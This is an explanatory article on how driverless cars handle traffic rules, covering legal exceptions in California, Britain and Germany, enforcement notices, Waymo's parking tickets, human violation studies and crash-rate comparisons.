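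Few studies have asked people about ordinary rule-breaking rather than unavoidable crashes. In one that did, *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), Suryana, Calvert and colleagues interviewed 18 experts from universities and industry about a car that can pass a cyclist only by crossing double yellow lines.

The interviewers asked what would happen next, and some of the experts volunteered what should happen. At least six thought the car should overtake. They argued that a car that stays behind a cyclist makes the cyclist nervous, holds up traffic and frustrates the passenger. Only one, the group's sole expert in automated vehicle law, said plainly that the car should stay behind. Several others expected the passenger to lose patience, take the wheel and overtake, which a robotaxi passenger can't do.

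The experts would not compromise on safety, but they thought a car could sometimes break the law. One thought a car should exceed the speed limit to keep up with traffic if that was safer, but should follow the law at roundabouts where human drivers routinely ignore it. These views are consistent if the test is whether breaking the rule reduces risk.

The researchers recruited a small group of experts through their own contacts and referrals, and most of the experts did not say what the car should do. The researchers also describe one expert as favouring strict rule-following in one passage and overtaking in another. The interviews are much more useful for the reasons the experts gave than for the proportion on each side.

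The scenario also doesn't specify how far the opposite lane is empty, which ought to decide the answer. Suppose the car is doing 12 m/s (27 mph) and the cyclist 6 m/s. To get from 15 m behind the cyclist to 15 m in front, the car has to gain 30 m, which takes five seconds. In that time it travels 60 m, and so does an oncoming car at the same speed, so the road must be clear for at least 120 m. Highway engineers often paint double lines because drivers can't see that far. If the car can see only 80 m, the experts' case for overtaking fails, since they put safety first.

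However, following the cyclist for a kilometre would take 167 seconds instead of 83, which could make the passenger late and would also delay everyone behind. Passing would therefore get the car around an obstruction, but it would also save time.

One expert pointed out that Britain lets drivers cross the line to pass a cyclist who is doing 10 mph or less. In this scenario the cyclist travels at half the car's speed, so the exception would apply only if the car had been doing 20 mph or less.

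### What the law allows

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, part of the rules the state adopted in April 2026, requires companies that want to run driverless cars to certify that their software is designed to obey the state's vehicle code and local traffic laws, "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of the people in the car or other road users. The exception clearly covers swerving to avoid a crash and clearly excludes rolling stops to save time. If nothing else in California law permits going round a van that is blocking the lane, the company has to argue that doing so makes somebody safer, perhaps because drivers stuck behind the robotaxi would otherwise overtake it recklessly. The company could make the same argument for speeding to match the flow of traffic, and it is stronger on a freeway than on a street where people cross.

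The word "necessary" is as open to interpretation here as in Pennsylvania's exception for obstructions. The company is the first to judge what is necessary, because it certifies its own design.

The same rules require a company to update its software by the date any change in traffic law takes effect. Written rules suit machines better in this respect, since a fleet can adopt a new speed limit overnight and millions of human drivers will not.

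In 2018 the Law Commission of England and Wales and its Scottish counterpart, which advise on law reform, asked the public whether a self-driving car should ever mount the pavement, exceed the speed limit or edge through pedestrians. They suggested that a car might mount the pavement to avoid a collision, let an emergency vehicle pass or keep traffic moving. They used "edging through" to mean driving in a way that could injure a pedestrian who refused to move. This would help a passenger surrounded by a hostile crowd, but it would also endanger people who are just slow to get out of the way.

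On speed, the commissions asked about the tolerance that the police already allow. Philip Brown's *My Car Broke the Law*, a Michigan Technology Law Review post, gives this as 10% of the limit plus 2 mph, or 35 mph in a 30 zone. Brown supports giving self-driving cars the same tolerance. He imagines a car that can only join a crowded highway safely by going 1 mph over the limit. A car that could never exceed the limit might have to brake hard, which the drivers behind would not expect. He also fears that a court would find the manufacturer negligent simply because its car broke the law. American courts generally excuse a violation when obeying would have been more dangerous, so the legal risk is probably smaller than he suggests.

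There is a good case for letting a self-driving car briefly exceed the speed limit to join a highway, but a permanent allowance to speed is much harder to justify. Suppose a child runs out in front of two cars that each take a second to react and then brake at 8 m/s². The car doing 30 mph stops in 24.6 m. After the same distance, the car that was doing 35 mph is still travelling at 22 mph. The police allow a margin above the limit partly because speedometers are imprecise and people's attention lapses. Software that always used the full margin would be treating 35 mph as the limit in a 30 mph zone.

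Parliament set a general standard instead of settling these questions one by one. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving car to be able to travel "safely and legally", and it counts as travelling legally if it has "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". The government must also publish safety principles that aim to make these cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. As of June 2025, the government planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

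This standard leaves room for occasional violations, such as mounting a kerb to avoid a crash. Planned rolling stops would be hard to fit within it, because a car designed to roll through stop signs commits an infraction each time it does so. Cases in between depend on what "acceptably low" means, which the Act doesn't define.

Germany added a more specific procedure to its Road Traffic Act in 2021. If a driverless car can continue only by breaking traffic law, it must put itself in a "minimal risk" condition, which usually means stopping in the safest available place with its hazard lights on. It then proposes a manoeuvre to a technical supervisor, a qualified person who can monitor the car from elsewhere, and sends the data needed to judge it. The car may carry out the manoeuvre only after the supervisor approves. If the supervisor proposes a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the car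 must not carry it out.

The procedure works well when a delivery van blocks the lane. The car stops, asks to cross the line and waits for an answer, so a person is responsible for the exception. The procedure rules out rolling stops and speeding, because a car can always continue after a full stop or within the speed limit. For crashes, where there is no time to ask anyone, the law separately requires a system designed to avoid and reduce harm, with human life as the top priority.

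Relying on a remote supervisor has weaknesses that Waymo's remote assistance has already shown. In Austin, a remote assistant wrongly told a car that a school bus had no active signals, and during San Francisco's power cut too many cars asked for help at once. German law requires the car to check the supervisor's instruction for danger, but the check relies on the car's own sensors, so it would not detect a child they had missed.

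### Who gets the ticket?

The San Bruno officers who pulled over the Waymo for its illegal U-turn couldn't write a ticket because California law had no way to cite a car without a driver. In *What happens when driverless cars break the law?*, DeGeurin (2026) describes human drivers and driverless cars as facing two different legal realities. Parking tickets are simpler because an officer can leave one on any windscreen. Maxwell reported in November 2026 that a Waymo had been driving around San Francisco with a parking ticket still attached.

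Other states closed the gap earlier. Under a 2017 Texas law, the owner of the automated driving system counts as the operator when police enforce traffic laws, whether or not anyone is in the car.

Since 1 July 2026, California police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The notice goes to the company and records the alleged violation, the time and place, and the car's number plate. *Vehicle Code section 38752* sets no fine, and a notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe. The company may dispute the notice.

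The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marked the incident as a possible danger to others. A company that fails to do so may lose its permit or have it restricted, according to California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), but the violation itself carries no penalty.

Before the DMV's 2026 rules, critics complained that the law did not specify what would happen to a company that received a notice, according to the trucking magazine Land Line. The rules partly address this by making a notice one of the grounds on which the department can demand information, including sensor data, video and a list of similar incidents. A notice works more like a report to a licensing authority than a speeding ticket.

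That may be a better way to deal with a company. A fine of a few hundred dollars means little to a business of Waymo's size, and paying it doesn't fix the software. Losing access to every freeway in the state costs far more. The DMV imposed that ban the day after a car tried to get past the patrol cars on I-280, and Waymo must now show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before they can return. The DMV based its decision on the incidents, and its explanation doesn't mention the new notices.

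But permits are poorly suited to punishing minor violations. No regulator will shut down a service because one car made an illegal U-turn, and California has not set a number of notices that would trigger action. It does set a threshold for human drivers. Running a stop sign adds a point to a driver's record, and a driver who gets four points in a year can lose their licence.

That threshold doesn't work for a fleet. If the fleet counts as one driver, it would lose its licence after four violations, even if it had driven 100 million miles that year. If the state instead allowed four violations for every 13,500 miles, which is what one person typically drives in a year, the same fleet could collect about 30,000 notices before the state acted. To choose a sensible limit between those two, the state would need to know how often human drivers break the same rules over the same distance.

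## Counting violations: machines against human drivers

No robotaxi company publishes how many traffic rules its cars break per mile. Waymo publishes more of the data needed to calculate this rate than its rivals do. Its safety page offers four files to download: the miles its cars have driven in each city, their crashes, a comparison of those crashes with human drivers', and the miles broken down by area. None of the files lists violations. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a crash study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, notes that other companies release little mileage or none. Without the miles, even a full list of those companies' violations wouldn't give a rate.

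The companies could produce these counts. A robotaxi records its speed, its position and what its sensors detect, so its owner can check afterwards whether it stopped at every red light. But a car that mistakes a red light for a green one will log a lawful crossing, and somebody has to review the video to find the mistake.

Researchers already count violations in simulators. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) tested four experimental driving models in simulated towns. One model, LMDrive, ran up to 2.89 red lights per kilometre, while another, Transfuser, never ran more than 0.21. But on one set of routes, Transfuser ignored 1.54 stop signs per kilometre and LMDrive ignored none. These models are far behind the software in a robotaxi, but their results show why a single figure for violations per mile could obscure large differences in which rules each system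 breaks.

The police count a human driver's violation only when they catch it, so their figures can make a common offence look rare. For *Compliance with Legal Regulations* (1968), Feest watched three stop signs in Berkeley, California, and found that 86% of drivers did not stop completely when nothing was crossing. Yet of the 22,158 citations the city's police issued for moving violations in 1966, only 617 were for stop signs.

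### Full stops at stop signs

Feest recorded 391 drivers. He left out anyone who had to wait for cross traffic, since they may have stopped for the traffic rather than the sign. Of the rest, 14% stopped fully, 62% rolled through slowly, 21% slowed only a little, and 4% didn't slow at all. A slow roll meant 2 to 10 mph, according to *Stop Sign Compliance*, a round-up of such studies on an Arizona cycling-law website. The Tesla feature that regulators objected to rolled through at up to 5.6 mph, so by that definition it did what most Berkeley drivers did.

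Cross traffic changes the result completely. Among the drivers who met some, 78% stopped fully.

The widest of the older studies, by Mounce in 1981, covered 2,830 drivers at 66 junctions. Violations were most common where the main road carried up to about 2,000 vehicles a day and least common above 5,000 to 6,000. They were also more common where drivers had a clear view. Drivers seem to treat a stop sign as an instruction to check for traffic and stop if necessary.

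Three of the six studies in this table come from the same round-up. The others are a video study of a New Zealand junction in Massey University's *Stop sign behaviour causes concern* (2018), a count by the television station NBC Connecticut in *Reckless on our Roads*, and Feest's study.

| Study | What the observers counted | Full stops |
|---|---|---|
| Feest, 1968 | 391 drivers at three signs in Berkeley, nothing crossing | 14% |
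| McKelvie, 1986 | Drivers with nothing crossing; a stop had to last two seconds | 24% |
| Trinkaus, 1997 | Drivers at four residential T-junctions over 17 years | From 37% down to 1% |
| Lebbon and colleagues, 2007 | Drivers with nothing crossing | 4.6% |
| Massey University, 2018 | Drivers at one junction with no obvious cross traffic | 17% |
| NBC Connecticut | More than 2,300 vehicles at five junctions | 24% |

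The spread is wide partly because the places differ. The signs Trinkaus studied were there to slow traffic on quiet streets, where drivers could see little reason to stop. But the observers agree that most drivers don't stop when nothing is coming, and this has been true for more than half a century.

The New Zealand researchers also looked at whether drivers imitate the car in front. Only 11% of drivers behind a car that failed to stop stopped themselves, against 17% of drivers with nobody in front. Following a car that did stop made no difference. The study covered only one junction, but the result is evidence against the idea that law-abiding robotaxis will teach people better habits by example.

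### Red lights, speeding and school buses

The rate of red-light running depends heavily on how it is defined. Suppose 1,000 drivers approach a light as it changes, eight cross in the first second of red, and two cross more than three seconds into it. The rate is 1% if every crossing counts and 0.2% with a three-second allowance. *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset* (2025) reports the rate under different allowances in recordings released by Waymo, and the rate fell as the allowance grew. The researchers also repaired gaps and errors in the record of which lights were red. This lowered the rate at every allowance they tried, so some of the apparent violations had been faults in the data.

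The cycling campaign group Bicycle Colorado used cameras and AI to monitor drivers at 82 traffic lights, 37 stop signs and 104 yield signs. *Driver Behavior Study Exposes Violations* projected 200,000 violations a day at those sites, or about 900 at each. Comparing that total with a robotaxi's record requires the number of passing vehicles. The total also includes seat belt violations and drivers' phone use, and the phone violations can't occur in a car without a driver.

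Speeding is so common that it matters how it is counted. In a 2018 survey quoted in the Arizona round-up, 99.97% of drivers admitted to some illegal behaviour on the road, such as speeding. Bicycle Colorado's observers counted any speed above the posted limit, so a driver doing 36 mph in a 35 mph zone counted the same as one doing 60. It is also unclear whether driving at 38 mph in a 35 mph zone for ten miles is one violation or ten. The share of miles driven above the limit, split by how far above, would be a fairer measure for both people and machines.

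The best-known national count is of vehicles illegally passing school buses. On one day in the 2025–26 school year, 101,334 bus drivers, about 26% of those in the country, recorded 56,024 vehicles passing them illegally, according to School Transportation News' *Illegal School Bus Passing Numbers Indicate Decrease, 'Still Too Many'* (2026). The state transport directors who run the survey scale this up to 38.4 million illegal passes a year, 2.3% fewer than the year before (School Bus Fleet, 2026).

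That is a little over one illegal pass per bus driver every two days, or about 100 in a 180-day school year. Austin's bus cameras record only about 14 a year per bus. Different counting methods probably account for part of this sevenfold difference. A bus driver can note any pass that looks illegal, while a camera programme that issues fines needs clear footage. The cameras may also have made Austin's motorists more careful.

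Neither count gives the chance that a driver who meets a stopped bus will pass it illegally. Suppose a bus makes 25 stops a day and meets four vehicles that should wait at each one. The national figure then implies one illegal pass in about 180 encounters. If the bus meets only one such vehicle at each stop, the rate is one in 45. The comparison with Waymo's cars also fails because the company has not published how often they meet stopped buses.

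### What parking tickets measure

Illegal parking is the only kind of robotaxi violation that outsiders can count in the thousands. San Francisco issued Waymo's cars 8,309 parking tickets between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, with fines totalling $957,008. The figures come from the city's transport agency, as reported in Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). Waymo received 4,178 tickets in 2025 and 4,131 in the first six and a half months of 2026, compared with 589 in all of 2024.

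The fleet grew quickly over that time, so tickets per mile are a better comparison than totals. In 2024, Waymo's cars drove 13.5 million driverless miles in San Francisco and got about 44 tickets per million miles. From the start of 2025 to June 2026, they drove about 66 million miles in the Bay Area and got roughly 120 tickets per million miles. The rate within San Francisco for this second period was higher than that, because some of the miles were in towns where the city's officers don't write tickets.

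So the rate nearly tripled. The cars may have become less strict about where they stop, gone more often to places with nowhere legal to stop, or encountered more traffic wardens. Drop-offs would be a better denominator than miles, because most tickets follow a drop-off. Waymo told The Washington Times (2025) that a car will stop in a restricted zone when the alternative is a busy road or a spot far from the passenger's destination.

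So many of these tickets result from a choice that taxi drivers also make. The most common type, with 2,038 tickets, was for stopping in zones reserved for transit (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*). The cars collected 577 tickets at one address near Fisherman's Wharf and 369 at another two blocks away. Those two addresses account for 11% of the total, so moving a couple of pick-up points could remove more tickets than a general improvement in parking.

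In Austin, city records obtained by The Wall Street Journal list 83 parking citations for Waymo since 2024, with fines totalling $9,325. Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit* counts 64 for tow-away zones, 13 for unpaid meters and nine for double parking. These add up to 86, perhaps because some citations cover two offences. The largest fine, $519, was for stopping in a space for disabled drivers.

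Human drivers' parking tickets aren't a very useful comparison. San Francisco issued about 1.2 million parking tickets in 2024, according to heise online's *Waymo*, and Waymo's cars received about one in 2,000 of them. But a private car is parked most of the time and can overstay a meter, while a robotaxi mostly stops for a minute or two.

Parking tickets also provide almost no evidence of how the cars behave while moving. California's police could not cite a driverless car for a moving violation until July 2026, so for almost all of this period a robotaxi that ran a hundred red lights in San Francisco would have had no moving citations, the same as one that never ran any.

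### How many clean encounters are enough

Suppose a company did open its logs and reported that its cars had met N red lights and run none. The 3/N limit that applied to Tesla's rolling stops applies here too, and it has a short derivation. If p is the true chance of running a red light, the chance of a perfect record is (1 − p)^N, and the limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05

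For small p this gives p ≈ 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To show that a car runs fewer than one red light in 1,000, the company needs about 3,000 red-light encounters with no violations. With one violation, the bound rises to about 4.7/N, so the company needs about 4,700 encounters in total to make the same claim.

The number of observations needed to show that a machine follows a rule better than people do depends on how often people follow it. At stop signs with nothing crossing, a few full stops are enough, because if 15% of drivers stop fully, three drivers picked at random would all do so only about once in 300 tries. If human drivers illegally pass a school bus once in 180 encounters, a fleet would need about 540 encounters without a violation to show that it does better.

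These are small numbers for a large fleet. In late 2025 Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. If they met one red light per mile, they would meet about 3,000 every 15 minutes. An outsider with a camera at a junction where a Waymo meets a red light every ten minutes would need about three weeks to record that many.

The formula assumes that the encounters are independent and alike. They aren't if most of them happen at a few familiar junctions, because a car that misreads one badly placed light may misread it every time. New software also weakens the old evidence. Waymo's cars began driving past school buses after a single software release, and even a clean record before then would not have predicted this.

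Cameras avoid most of the problems with logs and police records, because they record robotaxis and human drivers at the same junction, where both can be checked against the same rule. For *SinD 2.0* (2026), researchers recorded Chinese junctions from drones, matched each vehicle to the light for its lane, and listed those that crossed on red. They studied human drivers, but the same method would work in San Francisco, where Waymo's cars are easy to spot from above.

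### Crashes as indirect evidence

Until someone makes that comparison, most of the evidence is about crashes, which are only loosely connected to violations. Most drivers roll through stop signs, and very few of them crash as a result. A study of rural junctions in Kansas in 2000 found that the main cause of crashes was drivers misjudging the speed of approaching traffic and pulling out, rather than ignoring the stop sign. A self-driving car could therefore crash less often than people because it judges speed better, while breaking just as many rules.

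The IIHS study is the most careful independent comparison. Since 2021 a federal order has made companies report their automated cars' crashes, and for most of that time it covered even the slightest contact, but human drivers fail to report about half of all crashes to the police. To remove that mismatch, Teoh and colleagues took the reports from July 2021 to December 2024, merged the duplicates, and dropped incidents that happened off public roads or with a person driving, or that were not really crashes, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a car park.

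That left 736 crashes. The three researchers read the accounts and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had not had expensive sensors and a well-known brand. They kept 159, counting the doubtful cases as reportable. Waymo's cars, driving about 50 million miles with nobody at the wheel, accounted for 64 of these. The researchers compared this with police-reported crashes by human drivers over 222 billion miles in the same urban areas.

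| City | Waymo's driverless miles | Waymo's crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| All four | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Overall, Waymo's rate was 68% lower than the human rate. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher, with two crashes compared with an expected 1.9 for human drivers over the same distance. With so few crashes, Waymo's true rate there could be anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it.

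The mix of cities did not distort the overall figure, even though most of Waymo's miles were in Phoenix, where people crash more often than in San Francisco. At each city's own human rate, people would have had about 192 crashes over Waymo's miles. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer.

Some of the remaining biases work against Waymo. For example, the human figures leave out the many crashes that people never report. Other biases are harder to weigh. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers', and nobody publishes the mileage by speed limit needed to correct for this. The human average also includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so beating it is easier than matching a careful driver. The study also leaves out freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not go in those years, so it does not show how they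 behave there, the question that led California to bar them in November 2026.

No one had died in a crash involving Waymo's cars by the end of 2024, over 50 million miles of driving. Human drivers in the same places were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so an average driver would have had about one over that distance. By the rule of 3/N, the cars would have to drive about 136 million miles without a death to show that their fatal crash rate is below the human one.

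Waymo's own figures now cover far more driving, 271.3 million miles to June 2026. The company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer serious-injury crashes, about three instead of 58. In Austin, where its cars have driven 21 million miles, it reports 84% fewer injury crashes, which suggests that the IIHS result there was due to chance in a small sample.

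The size of these reductions depends on the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo estimates that people have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while IIHS estimates 1.27. Part of the gap comes from Waymo's correction for unreported crashes, which raises its rate by about half. Most of the rest probably comes from location. IIHS averages over the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo weights its figure towards the streets its cars use, which are denser and more dangerous. Weighting by street is reasonable, but it has a large effect on the benchmark. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in the Bay Area, which is 90% below the company's benchmark and 47% below the IIHS one.

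Empty cars also make the injury figures for driverless cars look better. About half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened with no passenger aboard, so nobody in the Waymo could be hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (ADS stands for automated driving system), estimated that this explains about 42% of the difference between how often driverless and human crashes injure someone. Having fewer people at risk is still a benefit, as Teoh and colleagues say, unless empty robotaxis add to the traffic.

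### Do law-abiding cars get hit from behind?

An old argument holds that cars that obey every rule are a hazard because the drivers behind don't expect them to stop. Crash reports from California gave this argument some support. In most of the crashes that companies reported there between 2014 and early 2017, a human driver ran into the back of an automated car that was stopped or nearly stopped, according to research that Jang cites.

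Those reports give the share of crashes that were rear-end collisions, but the argument is about the rate, which can be tested with IIHS's figures. In two-vehicle crashes, other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 13 times in 50 million miles, 40% less often than the roughly 22 times expected for an average human driver over the same distance. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle twice, 91% less often than the human figure, which was also about 22.

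This explains why the early reports were misleading. Every two-vehicle rear-end crash has one car in front and one behind, so human drivers as a group are in each role equally often. A car that hardly ever hits the car ahead will be the one struck in nearly all of its rear-end crashes, even if other drivers hit it less often than they hit each other.

The 40% reduction is uncertain, however, because it is based on only 13 crashes. The 95% confidence interval runs from 65% lower to 3% higher, so the rate could still equal the human one. Waymo's newer figures give some support to that possibility. They list 88 front-to-rear crashes with injuries in 271.3 million miles, when human drivers would have had 169. This 48% reduction is the smallest for any of the main crash types. A car that never hit anybody from behind, but was itself hit from behind at the ordinary rate, would have had about 85.

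Some of the 88 were presumably Waymo's fault, so the rate at which others hit its cars was probably a little below the rate for human drivers. But that calculation covers only crashes with injuries, and Waymos often have no one aboard to be injured, so it may understate how often people bump into them. The evidence doesn't support the claim that obeying the law makes these cars a bigger target. It does suggest that their risk of being hit from behind has fallen less than their other risks, which fits the accounts of a Waymo stopping in the middle of a turn and the driver behind failing to stop.

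Jang did not use mileage, so he could include every company. He compared the mix of crash types in federal reports on automated cars with a national sample of police-reported crashes, using a language model to sort the written accounts. In the more serious rear-end crashes, automated cars were behind 0.12 times as often as they were in front, compared with a ratio of 1 for human drivers. Without Waymo's cars the ratio was 0.14, but it was based on so few crashes that it could be anywhere from zero to 0.45.

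The method, called quasi-induced exposure, relies on the assumption that how often other people hit a car reflects only how much it is on the road. That assumption fails if automated cars brake abruptly. In IIHS's figures, others hit the automated cars 13 times and the automated cars hit others twice, a ratio of 0.15. If harsher braking doubled the 13 to 26, the ratio would fall to 0.08 and the cars would look better, although they hit others as often as before and had more crashes overall. Jang found that automated cars were not unusually likely to be standing still when someone hit them from behind, but that check would miss a car braking hard while still moving.

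He also found that the companies' wording had influenced the language model. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car was the one that hit, but the model classified only seven of them that way. He therefore used the recorded contact points for the ratio.

His other main finding concerns turns across oncoming traffic, where drivers must judge what someone else will do. Crashes during these turns made up a smaller share of the driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers', at 23% to 46% of the human share depending on the definitions. This result relies on how the language model sorted the crashes. When Jang instead counted every crash that involved a left turn or U-turn, the driverless cars' share was still lower in most versions of the analysis, but it was higher once he reweighted the human crashes to resemble the streets where automated cars drive.

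Waymo's own count supports the same conclusion more strongly. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. If about half of such crashes are the other driver's fault, cars that only avoided making mistakes themselves would still have had about 200. So Waymo's cars must also be avoiding most of the crashes that other people start by running a light or turning in front of them. This is the best available evidence that robotaxis can cope with people who break the rules, at least in the narrow sense of not colliding with them.

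### What crash figures leave out

Crash statistics don't include near misses or the drivers held up behind a car that waits for a very large gap to avoid a collision. The fault that sent Waymo's cars past school buses in 2025 led to no collisions that the company knew of, so it didn't affect the crash rate for those months.

In January 2025, police in Austin had a Waymo towed after it stopped partly across an active railway crossing. No train hit it, so crash statistics would not include the incident. A resident also complained that a Waymo had blocked the way in and out of a church car park for more than five minutes during Sunday services.

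San Francisco's transport agency calculated that its vehicles lost more than two hours of service in 2024 because Waymo's cars parked illegally or collided with them, The Washington Times reported. That is very little for a city's whole transit network, but the figure covers only delays to the agency's own vehicles, at a time when Waymo had about 300 cars in the city, a quarter of the number it now has in the Bay Area. Human drivers also double-park in front of buses, and without a figure for them it is impossible to tell whether Waymo's two hours were better or worse than average.

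Rudeness is the hardest to count. A driver who edges towards a pedestrian to hurry them along has not crashed and has usually not broken a rule that an officer would record. When a robotaxi does the same, the only record outside the company is the pedestrian's memory or any video they took.
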